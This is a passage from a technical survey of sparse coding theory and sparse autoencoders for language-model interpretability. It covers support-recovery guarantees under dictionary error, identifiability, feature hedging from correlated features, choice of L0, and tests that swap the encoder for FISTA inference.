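The inner-product rule needs no list of allowed latents, so a theorem about it must show that it finds the support. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) prove this in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*. Their rule keeps the latents whose inner products exceed C/2 in absolute value, where C is a lower bound on the absolute value of every non-zero feature value. With high probability, the latents it keeps are exactly the true support, and their signs are correct.

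The conditions are as follows:

- The coherence of the true dictionary is at most 1/(2k), and k is at least of the order of log n, where n is the number of features.
- The largest column error is below a small constant divided by √(log n).
- Given the support, the non-zero values are independent, have mean zero and rarely stray far from their typical size.
- No non-zero value is smaller in size than C.

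The proof splits the inner product for latent i into a signal and cross-talk:

dᵢ·x = (dᵢ·fᵢ)zᵢ + Σ (dᵢ·fⱼ)zⱼ, summed over the other active features j.

If feature i is absent, the signal is zero. If it is present, the size of the signal is at least (1 − ε²/2)C, because the cosine between dᵢ and fᵢ is at least 1 − ε²/2. It remains to show that the cross-talk is smaller than C/4 for every latent, so that C/2 separates the present features from the absent ones.

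Because the values are independent with mean zero, the cross-talk also has mean zero, and its variance is proportional to the sum of the squared cosines (dᵢ·fⱼ)². Each cosine comes partly from the coherence of the true directions and partly from the column error dᵢ − fᵢ. A single vector cannot align closely with many nearly orthogonal directions, so the column error adds at most a small multiple of ε² to the sum, no matter how many features are active. A standard tail bound then shows that large cross-talk is so unlikely that it probably occurs on none of the n latents. This last step introduces the dependence on log n.

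The permitted tilt therefore does not shrink as k grows, unlike in the worst-case bound, because the signs are random. Suppose latent i tilts by 10°, evenly towards each of 20 orthogonal features that are all active. If their values are a or −a at random, the leakage is typically about 0.17a. If the values are all +a, with the same sign, as in an SAE, the leakage is √20 times as large, or about 0.78a, which is enough to pass the threshold. The mean-zero assumption is false for non-negative codes, so the lemma does not cover SAEs directly. An encoder bias can correct for this leakage only on average, as described earlier.

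Arora and colleagues also prove a version of the result for many more active features, up to the order of m/log m in m dimensions, if the set of active features is chosen uniformly at random. This randomness keeps the features that a latent's direction tilts towards from being active together too often. Real data probably doesn't meet this condition, since some topics and grammatical forms regularly occur together.

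### Why weak features fall outside the lemma

The proof depends on the lower limit C. With strong features at ±1 and a threshold of 0.5, the rule discards any feature at 0.1, even if every direction is perfect. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would keep the weak feature, but cross-talk from the strong ones would then have to be ten times smaller. That requires column errors ten times smaller and also less cross-talk between the true directions, which better learning cannot reduce. Because this second part grows like √k, cutting it tenfold at the same coherence requires a hundredth as many active features.

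The guarantee thus applies to features that are either absent or clearly present. Arora and colleagues note that this restriction makes the problem much easier, and that iterative solvers are unnecessary when the non-zero values do not vary widely. The linear sparse model does not itself imply a gap between zero and the smallest non-zero value. If a feature's values run continuously down to zero, any threshold that suppresses cross-talk will also miss the feature some of the time.

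The lemma is also one step in a proof that learning succeeds. If the support and signs are correct, an update based on the reconstruction error moves every learned direction closer to the true one, even though inner products give inexact values. The column errors shrink by a constant factor per step until they are of the order of √(k/m), or k/m with unlimited data. For k = 40 and m = 768, these are 0.23 and 0.05, which would be 13° and 3° if the unstated constants were one. These limits are upper bounds, so the true error could be smaller. Even so, the inexact codes prevent a stronger guarantee. Arora and colleagues could prove convergence to a negligible error when they changed the decoding step to project the direction being updated out of all the others.

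### The Lasso with the direction errors treated as noise

The Lasso is harder to analyse with a wrong dictionary because its solution has no simple formula. Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013), in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, avoid the difficulty by rewriting the input as

x = Dz + (F − D)z.

This form treats the learned dictionary as exactly right and the input as containing noise, w = (F − D)z. The noise depends on which features are present and need not average to zero, so statistical results that assume independent noise do not apply. Agarwal and colleagues instead use a theorem by Emmanuel Candès that holds for any noise of bounded length. The theorem applies to a constrained form of the Lasso, which finds the code with the smallest ‖ẑ‖₁ among those that reconstruct x to within a chosen tolerance.

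The theorem depends on the restricted isometry constant of the dictionary. This is the smallest δ for which every code v with at most 2k non-zero entries satisfies

(1 − δ)‖v‖₂² ≤ ‖Dv‖₂² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖₂².

A small δ means that any 2k learned directions are nearly orthogonal. The error in the code is at most a constant times the tolerance if δ is below √2 − 1 (about 0.41) and the tolerance is at least the length of the noise. For δ up to 0.2, the constant is 8.5.

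If features take only the values 1, 0 and −1, a small enough dictionary error allows exact recovery of the code. The noise has length at most kε. If ε is at most 1/(20k), the noise is at most 0.05, so the code is off by at most 8.5 × 0.05 = 0.43. This is less than 0.5, so rounding each entry to the nearest allowed value gives the exact code. With exact codes for enough inputs, ordinary linear regression then recovers the true directions exactly. For k = 20, however, the guarantee requires every column error in the starting dictionary to be at most 0.0025, an angle of 0.14°.

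### When an inactive latent stays inactive

Candès's theorem bounds the total error but gives little insight into when a particular latent starts to fire. The Lasso's optimality condition is more informative. At the solution, the inner product of a latent's direction with the residual x − Dẑ has size exactly λ if the latent is active and at most λ if it is inactive. An inactive latent's margin is the gap between λ and the size of this inner product. Changing the dictionary changes the residual, and the latent stays inactive as long as the resulting change in its inner product does not exceed the margin.

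Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, turn this into a theorem about two dictionaries applied to the same input, which has length at most one. Suppose that all but k latents have a margin of at least τ under the first dictionary. Measure the difference between the dictionaries by E, the largest length that their difference matrix gives to any code of length one. If E is at most τ²λ/43, those latents stay inactive under the second dictionary, and the two codes differ by at most

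3E√k/(λσ²),

where σ is now the smallest singular value of any k columns in either dictionary. A smaller penalty λ weakens the guarantee twice, since it lowers the permitted E and raises the bound on the change.

A second theorem guarantees that the two supports are identical if every active latent has a value above τ and every inactive latent has a margin above τ. These conditions are stricter than the first theorem's, but the permitted E is proportional to τ instead of τ². The first theorem allows a few latents to be close to firing, because we can count them among the k and require a good margin only for the others.

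Both limits on E are tiny in practice. For 20 equal features with orthogonal directions, an input of length one, λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the first theorem applies only if E is at most 0.000006, and the second only if E is at most 0.00023. E is at least as large as the largest column error, so no direction can be off by more than about 0.0003° for the first theorem or 0.013° for the second. E also covers every column of the dictionary, including those for latents unrelated to this input, and it can be much larger than any single column error.

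Even within these limits, the theorems compare one Lasso code with another. If the first dictionary is the true one, the penalty already makes its Lasso code smaller than the true values, and the effect of the tilts is in addition to this shrinkage.

### Explicit constants for twenty active features

Mu (2026), in *Sparsity Induced Identifiability in Matrix Tri-Factorisation*, states a version of the noise argument for features of unequal strength and gives all its constants. The paper is about splitting a data matrix into three factors, but the lemma applies to any sparse code. Let the non-zero values lie between v and V in size, and let c be the largest column error. The procedure solves the constrained Lasso with a tolerance of kVc, then sets every entry below 8.6kVc to zero. Under the conditions in the table, the result has exactly the right support.

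| | General limit | k = 20, equal values | k = 20, tenfold range of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of the true dictionary | 0.05/k | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Largest column error c | v/(17.2·V·k) | 0.0029 | 0.00029 |
| Angular error | – | 0.17° | 0.017° |
| Possible error in each value | 8.5kVc | 0.49V | 0.049V |

A separate requirement, c ≤ 1/(40√k), is less strict in both examples. The factor 17.2 is twice the threshold's 8.6 because an absent feature can reach 8.5kVc in the Lasso solution and a present one can lose as much, so v has to be at least about twice that for a threshold to fit in between. The guarantee covers which latents fire but only loosely limits the error in how strongly they fire. At the limit, the weakest feature's value may still be wrong by 49%.

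The lemma states the lower limit v only for the largest entry of the code, but its proof applies the limit to every non-zero entry. One step of the proof also takes the smaller of two quantities where it should take the larger. Recalculating that step gives a restricted isometry constant of at most 0.18 for the learned dictionary, which is still below the 0.2 that the factor 8.5 requires, so the constants in the table hold.

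The coherence limit is even harder to meet than the angular one. By the Welch bound, a dictionary in 768 dimensions can have a coherence of 0.0025 only if it contains at most 771 directions, three more than the number of dimensions. A dictionary of 16,384 directions would need at least 14,863 dimensions. With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the lemma can apply only to inputs with a single active feature.

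Mu's procedure also uses c to set both the tolerance and the threshold, and nobody knows c for a trained SAE.

### Why a limit of 0.17° does not imply failure above it

If its other conditions hold, the lemma guarantees that errors below 0.17° leave the support unchanged. It doesn't cover larger errors, and its proof uses several conservative bounds, each of which lowers the limit. The proof assumes that all 20 column errors point the same way, although errors in random directions would produce a remainder about 4.5 (√20) times shorter. It multiplies the remainder by 8.5, whereas least squares on the correct support of a nearly orthogonal dictionary would multiply it by about one. It then allows the entire error to fall on one latent, although the error might be spread over many.

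If 20 of 768 orthogonal features in 768 dimensions are active at the value a, and every learned direction is tilted by 30° at random, the inner-product rule gives the active latents about 0.87a and the inactive ones about zero, each with a typical deviation of 0.08a. A threshold of a/2 is more than four typical deviations from both groups, so it nearly always finds the right support, even though the angular errors are 180 times the lemma's limit.

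Some of the strictness is still justified. If all 20 directions tilt away from the direction of one absent feature, an exact solve gives that feature's latent a value of 20a·tan θ, which reaches half the value of a true feature when θ is 1.4°. The constrained Lasso, with its generous tolerance, might avoid this error, but a limit of tens of degrees could not hold for every arrangement and every way of computing the code.

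None of the explicit limits above applies at the recovery thresholds mentioned earlier (cosines of 0.8 and 0.9), where the code's accuracy depends on which way the learned directions tilt. The proofs therefore cannot show whether a trained SAE's codes are accurate, so their accuracy has to be measured.

### Codes that remain ambiguous with a fixed dictionary

All these guarantees also need some form of near-orthogonality among the active directions. Without it, the support can be uncertain even if the directions are exact. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves this by constructing a dictionary in which two encoders with the same number of active latents reconstruct every input equally well but activate different latents on some inputs.

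The construction works in two dimensions. Let two learned directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let two more be the unit vectors along (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Either pair spans the plane. The input (1, 1) can be written using the first pair with values of 1 and 1, or the second pair with values of about 0.75 each. Both codes have two active latents and no reconstruction error, so a TopK SAE's loss is the same for both. An L1 penalty would favor the second code, whose values have the smaller sum, even if the network had used the first.

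Requiring non-negative values removes some of the ambiguity. For the input (1, 0), the second pair would need values of 1.49 and −0.75, and an SAE cannot produce the negative one. Both pairs remain possible when the input's two coordinates are within a factor of two of each other.

No angular error is small enough to be safe in a dictionary like this. Suppose the network used the first pair, and the learned version of (1, 0) tilts even slightly out of the plane. The first pair can no longer reconstruct (1, 1) exactly, but the second pair still can. A solver that looks for the best reconstruction with two latents will then choose the second pair, so the code will contain neither true feature.

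The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that SAEs learn them. In the full construction, all the directions lie in a space with only as many dimensions as there are active latents, so the dictionary could not represent the varied activations of a language model.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, two SAEs have nearly the same directions and codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. The remaining differences vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero. The proof assumes that both SAEs reconstruct almost every input to within a small error, and that latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations and with sufficiently varied values. It also assumes near-orthogonality within each set of latents made by combining the active latents of two inputs in the data. Ordinary restricted isometry would require this for every possible set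 of 2k latents, which nobody can check for a large dictionary. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, they found that their original assumption about varied values was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

This theorem is about agreement between two SAEs, which could both learn directions that the network does not use. It also describes the limit of perfect reconstruction, but the TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on the language model Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active at once, left about 17% of the squared length of its inputs unexplained.

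They also estimated how far the SAE's directions are from orthogonal. For the 80 latents that respond most strongly to an input, they calculated the average squared deviation from 1 of the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S, which would all equal 1 if the directions were orthogonal. The result was 0.183, while 80 random directions in the same 768 dimensions would give about 0.10. The restricted isometry constant must be at least the square root of 0.183, or 0.43. Candès's theorem requires a constant of no more than 0.41, so the Lasso guarantee built on it does not cover this SAE, even with no angular error.

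Reducing the overlap seems to make codes more reproducible. Nelson and colleagues added a penalty on these eigenvalue deviations to a variant of the SAE that allows negative values, which lowered the measure from 0.183 to 0.114. The learned directions agreed slightly less between training runs, with the average cosine falling from 0.873 to 0.858. But when a separate solver computed codes from each run's dictionary, the overlap between the supports rose from 0.40 to 0.47, where 1 would mean identical supports. The error formula predicts this if the smaller denominator was a larger problem than the column errors. Without the true directions, however, the comparison can show only that the codes became more consistent.

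## Correlated features and a sparsity budget set too low

Learned directions distort the activations most when they tilt towards other features, and training can produce such tilts systematically. If an SAE has too few latents, or can use too few at a time, some features in an input get no latent of their own. Tilting each available latent's direction towards features that often occur with its own feature then lowers the reconstruction error. Training can introduce these tilts even if it starts from the true directions.

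### Why one latent mixes two correlated features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the smallest case, an SAE with a single latent. The inputs contain two orthogonal features, each with a value of 1 when present. Ideally, the latent would track feature 1 and ignore feature 2. If the features are correlated, the latent's direction also includes part of feature 2, an effect Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging.

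Let q₁ be the probability that feature 2 is present when feature 1 is present, and q₀ the probability that feature 2 is present when feature 1 is absent. Suppose the latent fires only when feature 1 is present. When feature 1 is absent, the SAE returns only its decoder bias b, and the best bias for those inputs is their average, q₀f₂. When feature 1 is present, the latent must reconstruct x − b, which is f₁ + (1 − q₀)f₂ if feature 2 is also present and f₁ − q₀f₂ if it is not.

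Let the learned direction be d = cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · f₂. The best value for the latent is the inner product of d with x − b, and using it lowers the squared error by the square of that inner product. For a small θ in radians, the square is about 1 + 2(1 − q₀)θ with feature 2 and 1 − 2q₀θ without it. Averaging the two with weights q₁ and 1 − q₁ gives

1 + 2(q₁ − q₀)θ.

If the features are positively correlated, q₁ is larger than q₀, so tilting towards f₂ lowers the error. If they are negatively correlated, tilting away from f₂ lowers it. If they are independent, neither tilt gives this first-order reduction. The omitted terms are of order θ², so for correlated features a small enough tilt in the right direction always lowers the error overall.

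The trained SAEs behaved as the calculation predicts. Feature 1 was present on 25% of inputs in each row below.

| q₁ | q₀ | Correlation | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | none | d = f₁, and a bias of 0.2 along f₂ |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | positive | d tilted towards f₂ if the L1 penalty was weak |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | negative | d tilted away from f₂ whatever the L1 penalty |

The calculated error is lowest at a tilt of about 7° towards f₂ in the second row and 6° away from it in the third. If feature 2 accompanies a fifth of feature 1's occurrences and never appears without it, the best tilt is 13°, which makes the component along f₂ 0.24 times the component along f₁. This is close to the ratio of about a quarter that Chanin and colleagues report for a latent trained in that case. If feature 2 instead accompanied three quarters of feature 1's occurrences, the best tilt would be about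 40°, almost halfway between the features.

The L1 penalty helps correct the tilt only when the features are positively correlated. A latent tilted towards f₂ also fires weakly when feature 2 is present alone, and the penalty adds to the loss on those inputs. Raising the penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the tilt. A latent tilted away from f₂ does not fire on those inputs, so correcting the tilt would not reduce the penalty.

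As a control, Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent and kept the weak penalty of 0.001. The SAE then recovered both features exactly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated. In this toy model, correlation therefore causes errors only when the SAE has fewer latents than features.

### Missing latents in a language model

Language models probably have more features than any SAE has latents, so hedging should be common. Because the true feature directions in a language model are unknown, Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If the old latents had absorbed parts of features that now had their own latents, those parts should move out of the old directions. They then measured how much of the difference between the two copies' old directions lay in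 the space spanned by the new directions, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

On Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, the result was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, but it was still above zero at the largest width, 65,536. In one easily interpreted example, a latent added to an SAE that already had 8,192 came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. Among the old latents, the one that lost the most along the new direction fired on "rel", the HTML attribute that those links use.

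The random baseline makes this evidence weaker than it looks. Activations vary little along most random directions, while any change during training tends to be along directions in which they vary a lot. The measure ignores sign, so an old direction that moved towards a new one would also count as hedging. The style-sheet example avoids this problem because the researchers looked specifically for a loss.

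The measure depended much less on L0 than on width. But adding latents does not let more of them fire at once, so this test could miss mixing that a low L0 causes.

### Composed features and the sparsity penalty

An earlier forum post, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024), blamed the sparsity penalty. It pointed out that an SAE can lower its L1 penalty by giving a common combination of features, or composed feature, its own latent. If two orthogonal features are both present at 1, separate latents have values that sum to 2, while one latent pointing halfway between them needs a value of only 1.41. The learned direction is then 45° from each true direction, and the latent may still have a plausible interpretation, such as "the word 'the' in mathematical prose".

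Till expected extra latents to help only partly. If the features occur together in varying proportions, the SAE could use the new latents for more mixtures and still leave a rare feature without its own latent. He suggested discouraging overlap by adding the absolute cosines between learned directions to the loss. In a commenter's quick trial on a one-layer model, a related penalty lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828 at a similar L0, but this is weak evidence about whether the directions became more accurate.

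Hedging, by contrast, comes from the squared error alone, so TopK SAEs are not safe from it.

### Enough latents but too few active at once

*Sparse but Wrong* gives the SAE as many latents as there are features and limits how many can fire. Most of its experiments use BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs. The number of active latents can differ between inputs, so L0 is the average number per input and need not be a whole number.

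The first toy model has five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 is correlated with each of the other four, which are not correlated among themselves. An SAE trained with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly. A second SAE started at the correct solution and was trained with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a component of feature 0 but none of one another. Each component had the same sign as that feature's correlation with feature 0. Because training started at the correct solution, a bad starting point cannot explain the result.

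The ICML 2026 version of the paper proves, for any number of features, that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss when the sparsity limit is too low. The proof assumes a TopK SAE with orthogonal true directions, the same weights in encoder and decoder, and no biases. Suppose that on some inputs features i and j are both present, with values mᵢ and mⱼ, but the limit lets latent i fire and not latent j. Tilting dᵢ by a small amount ε towards fⱼ lowers the squared error on those inputs by about 2ε·mᵢ·mⱼ and changes it on all other inputs only by order ε², so the total loss falls when ε is small enough.

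Mixing two correlated features in one direction can reduce the error substantially. In a worked example where only one latent can fire per input, feature 1 is present alone on 40% of inputs, and both features are present at equal strength on another 40%. The average squared error is 0.4 with the correct direction for feature 1, but falls to 0.154 with a direction made of 60% feature 1 and 40% feature 2, rescaled to length one.

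This proof explains only tilts towards other features. Both values are positive, so tilting towards fⱼ always lowers the error, even if the two features rarely occur together. The paper extends the argument to negative tilts, but that requires a decoder bias, which the proof omits. With a bias, the argument is the same as for a single latent. The best bias already supplies the average amount missing along fⱼ, so the sign of the tilt depends on whether more or less than the average is missing when latent i fires.

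The larger toy model has 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with random positive and negative correlations between them. The probability that a feature is present falls linearly from 0.345 for the most common to 0.05 for the rarest. The paper gives the true L0 as 11, although these probabilities add up to 9.9.

| L0 of the SAE | Learned directions |
|---|---|
| 5 | every latent mixes features, especially those for common features |
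| 11 | all correct |
| 18 | some latents mix features, but many are correct |

A high L0 causes mixing for a different reason, which the paper does not analyse in detail. When the SAE can use more latents than there are features present, it can reconstruct one feature by combining several learned directions. Many dictionaries then give nearly the same error, including ones where two latents combine to represent a feature that lies midway between them. Training therefore neither favours nor penalises the correct directions.

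Further training runs provide more evidence of this difference. An SAE still learned the correct features when its L0 started at 20 and was gradually lowered to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when the L0 started at 2 and was raised to 11. The mixtures learned at a low L0 seem to be a local minimum that training cannot easily leave, so correcting the L0 late in training is not enough.

### Reconstruction can favour the wrong directions

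On 100,000 synthetic inputs, an SAE built from the true directions and restricted to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the SAE trained at that L0, whose directions are wrong, had an error of 2.73. The SAE with the true directions has the higher error because it has to leave out about six of the eleven features in a typical input. The trained SAE leaves out as many latents, but those it keeps also reconstruct part of what is missing.

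Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction quality against L0 and preferring the design that reconstructs better at the same L0. In this toy model, they would reject an SAE with perfectly correct directions at any L0 below 11. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct SAE, although their directions barely resembled the true ones.

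Reconstruction can still be useful at some values of L0. At the true L0, the trained SAE had the correct directions and reconstructed well. But nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so a better score on such a plot may come from either better directions or more mixing.

### What a mixed latent reads

Suppose a latent's direction is feature 1 plus 20% of feature 2, or d = (f₁ + 0.2f₂)/√1.04. This direction is 11.3° away from feature 1, a cosine similarity of 0.98. In the one-latent toy SAEs, the encoder and decoder mixed the features in about the same proportion, so inner products with d approximate the activations fairly well. The table leaves out biases and also includes the negative mixture, (f₁ − 0.2f₂)/√1.04.

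| Features present | Correct direction | +20% mixture | −20% mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Feature 2 at 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Both at 10 | 10 | 11.8 | 7.8 |
| Feature 1 at 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Feature 1 at 2, feature 2 at 10 | 2 | 3.9 | 0 |

With the positive mixture, the latent fires at 2.0 when only the correlated feature is present, the same value as for a weak feature 1 alone. A threshold of 3 would remove the false firing, but the latent would then detect a weak feature 1 only when the correlated feature is also present.

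The reconstruction is also wrong when feature 2 is absent. If feature 1 is present at 10, the latent adds 9.8d, which includes 1.9 units of feature 2. Another latent that points along f₂ cannot remove them, since its activation cannot be negative.

The negative mixture causes errors on the unusual inputs that contain both features. The latent reads 7.8 instead of 10 when both are strong, and it misses feature 1 when that feature is weak. Someone who inspects only the latent's strongest activations is unlikely to notice the errors, because those activations come mostly from inputs without feature 2.

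Small amounts of several other features in a latent can add up. Suppose the latent contains 20% of each of five features that often accompany feature 1. Its cosine similarity with f₁ is still 0.91, above the stricter recovery threshold of 0.9. The latent's activation is 9.1 when feature 1 is present alone at 10, and also 9.1 when all five companions are present at 10 without feature 1, so no activation threshold can separate the two inputs.

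For these readings, we assume that the encoder contains the same mixture as the decoder. If the two can differ, the error can move to feature 2's own latent, as in the two-feature case. For an L0 that is too high, *Sparse but Wrong* reports the directions but not the activations, so we don't know how much of a feature each latent takes.

### Looking for mixing in the decoder

Because reconstruction cannot identify the correct L0, *Sparse but Wrong* proposes two measurements that use the learned directions.

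The simpler metric is decoder pairwise cosine, the average absolute cosine over all pairs of learned directions. If latents i and j track orthogonal features but their directions also contain components γᵢ and γⱼ of a third feature, the cosine between them is γᵢγⱼ instead of zero. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. Till wanted to penalise the same quantity, but here it is used to compare trained SAEs.

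For a 20% admixture, each component is 0.196 and the cosine is 0.038. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B have an average absolute cosine of 0.017, so a pair with a shared admixture should stand out. The average over all pairs will rise noticeably only if many pairs share an admixture. The measure also cannot distinguish a mixed latent from one whose true direction is close to another feature's.

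The other measurement takes a batch of training activations, subtracts the decoder bias from each, and computes the inner product of each result with every learned direction. It sorts all these inner products from largest to smallest and takes the value at rank n times the batch size, where n is well above any plausible L0. Most latents should have little to do with a given input, so this value should be near zero. If each direction contains parts of many features, inner products will be further from zero even for latents whose own feature is absent.

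With n set to 12 or 18 in the larger toy model, the projection value was lowest at an L0 of 11. It rose sharply at lower L0 and was nearly flat just above 11. It is therefore better for detecting that L0 is too low than for precisely estimating the right L0.

For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many values of L0. They compared the projection value with results from more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a classifier can detect a labelled concept from a few latents. At layer 12, the projection value was lowest at an L0 of about 200 to 250, close to the L0 that gave the best probing scores. At layer 5, it rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, but the curve was shallow at higher L0, so there was no clear minimum. Probing scores again peaked near the point where the rise began. In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the projection value had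 a clear minimum at about the same L0.

The researchers argue from this evidence that most public SAEs are too sparse. Many SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring them, have an L0 below 100.

Two indirect measures thus suggest that a low L0 is harmful, but neither compares a learned direction with a true one. Probing scores could also fall at a low L0 because the SAE leaves out useful features, even if its directions are right. The choice of n adds some uncertainty, because the best results on language models came from n = 16,000, nearly half of the 32,768 latents. The value at that rank lies just above the median of all the inner products, so a slight shift of the whole distribution could affect it as much as a change in the distribution's width.

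### Whether a network has one correct L0

A toy model has a true L0 by construction, but a trained network may not. Different inputs can contain different numbers of features. If a feature's strength runs continuously down to zero, the number also depends on how weak a feature must be to count as absent.

BatchTopK addresses the first difficulty because its L0 is only an average over the training inputs. The researchers also concede that a single L0 may not suit every latent. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they plotted all the projections for SAEs with different L0 values. At an L0 of 750, the peak around zero was narrower than at 200, which suggests cleaner latents, but a second group of large projections had appeared. They suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents, which fired too often, and still too low for others, which did not fire often enough.

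They suggest giving each latent its own threshold, as JumpReLU does. In the toy model, JumpReLU SAEs settled near an L0 of 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties. On Gemma-2-2B, they did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at probing when L0 was high. But their projection value rose little at high L0 and had a clear minimum only for n = 16,000, so the proposed diagnostic is less informative for them.

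The toy SAEs in *Sparse but Wrong* have one latent for every feature. An SAE with fewer latents than features can mix features at any L0, as the one-latent SAE did. Setting its L0 to the number of features present in an input would also be too high, because the SAE can track only some of them. An L0 of 200 to 250 may therefore suit these SAEs of 32,768 latents even if Gemma-2-2B uses a different number of features on a typical input.

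## Replacing the encoder while keeping the learned directions

When a trained SAE returns a wrong code, the cause may be its directions, its encoder or both. One way to find out is to keep the directions and replace the encoder by solving the Lasso for each input. If the codes become accurate, the encoder was at fault, but if they stay wrong, better inference on the same directions won't fix them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran this test on synthetic data and concluded that the directions limit the accuracy of SAE codes more than the encoder does. Their own results and a larger test from October 2026 suggest a narrower conclusion, that better inference hardly helps when the directions are badly wrong but helps a lot when they are nearly right.

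The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by computing codes in one pass instead of solving for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough to return an optimal code for every activation and learns to do so in training.

### The data and the five conditions

Each synthetic input contains k active features with random values between 0 and 1. Every feature has a random direction, and there are more features than dimensions. The smaller model discussed below has 100 features, 10 of them active in each input, and 47 dimensions. This is about the fewest dimensions at which per-input inference with the true directions works reliably.

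The held-out inputs contain combinations of features that never occur in training. In training, whenever feature 1 is active, the other active features all come from the first half of the feature list. When feature 1 is inactive, any other features can occur together. In the held-out inputs, feature 1 is always active and the other active features all come from the second half. An encoder can do well in training by treating the features that usually accompany feature 1 as evidence for it, but this shortcut fails on the held-out inputs. Per-input inference cannot learn the shortcut because it uses only the current input and the dictionary.

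| Condition | Source of the directions | How the code is computed |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | SAE training | one pass through the encoder |
| Frozen decoder | the same SAE | FISTA, starting from zero |
| Refined | the same SAE | FISTA, starting from the SAE's code |
| DL-FISTA | classical dictionary learning | FISTA |
| Oracle | the true directions | FISTA |

Classical dictionary learning alternates between computing codes with FISTA, using the current directions, and updating the directions to lower the reconstruction error while those codes are held fixed. The main comparison used 10 active features and 5,000 training inputs at every number of features tested.

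### One step of FISTA

FISTA solves the Lasso with penalty λ by repeating the update

ẑ ← S(q + η·Dᵀ(x − Dq)).

Here q is the current code plus a fraction of its last change, which speeds up convergence. The difference x − Dq is the part of the input that q does not yet reconstruct. Multiplying it by Dᵀ takes its inner product with every learned direction, so a latent's value rises if its direction matches something still missing and falls if q already contains too much along that direction. The step size η is at most one divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which keeps the steps from overshooting. S then moves every entry towards zero by ηλ and sets to zero any entry that would change sign.

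In the first worked example, the two learned directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), have a cosine of 0.6. For an input that contains only feature 1, at a value of 1, the first step with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.625 gives latents of 0.56 and 0.31, and the second value is leakage. The next two steps lower the leakage to 0.22 and then 0.13, while the first latent rises to 0.66 and then 0.75. The latents eventually settle at 0.9 and 0. An encoder that used the decoder's own directions could compute only the first step.

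The Lasso is convex, so the starting point does not affect the final solution. After 100 steps, FISTA reached the same MCC from zero as from the SAE's code. With ten steps or fewer, the SAE's code was a slightly better starting point for TopK and made almost no difference for the other SAEs. The refined condition is therefore mainly a check that FISTA converged.

### Large differences between dictionaries

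The SAE's own codes, the frozen-decoder codes and the refined codes all had an MCC of about 0.15 to 0.4. DL-FISTA reached 0.75 to 0.95. FISTA with the true directions reached at least 0.95 on familiar combinations, so the inputs contain enough information to recover the codes. All conditions except the SAE's own codes use the same inference method, so the large differences among them must come from the dictionaries.

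But classical dictionary learning does better only for the smaller models. At 5,000 features its MCC was about the same as the SAEs', and at 10,000 it was about 0.3.

| | 100 features | 5,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, TopK | 0.93 | 0.2 to 0.35 |
| Cosine, DL-FISTA | above 0.9 | about 0.25 |
| Precision, ReLU | about 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Precision, JumpReLU | about 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Precision, TopK | 0.49 | 0.03 |
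| Precision of a random choice | 0.1 | 0.002 |

With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs fired about 90% of their latents on each input, so their precision was no better than chance. With 5,000 features, ReLU fired about 120 latents per input, and on average only one of them matched a feature that was present. JumpReLU fired about 300, of which one or two were correct. TopK fired the right number of latents, ten, but none was correct on at least about two-thirds of inputs. Keeping each SAE's active latents and recalculating their values by least squares lowered the MCC further, which suggests that the main problem was which latents fired.

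The results for 5,000 features may reflect a shortage of data more than a property of SAEs. With 5,000 training inputs and 10 active features per input, each feature occurs only about ten times. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the amount of data only for the 100-feature model. In that model, each feature also occurs about ten times when there are 100 inputs, and DL-FISTA reached an MCC of only 0.5, compared with 0.98 for 1,000 inputs. More data did not help the SAEs in the same way. ReLU and TopK levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 inputs, and JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

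The cosines at 5,000 features may even be no better than chance. The formula 2k·ln(n/k), which gives 47 dimensions for 100 features, gives 125 for 5,000. If the larger model had 125 dimensions, matching 5,000 random directions to the true ones would also give an average cosine of about 0.3.

### Column lengths and the sparsity penalty

A dictionary's columns could have the wrong lengths as well as the wrong directions. In the trained SAEs, the lengths were about right. Rescaling the columns to length one, or to the true lengths, did not change the MCC.

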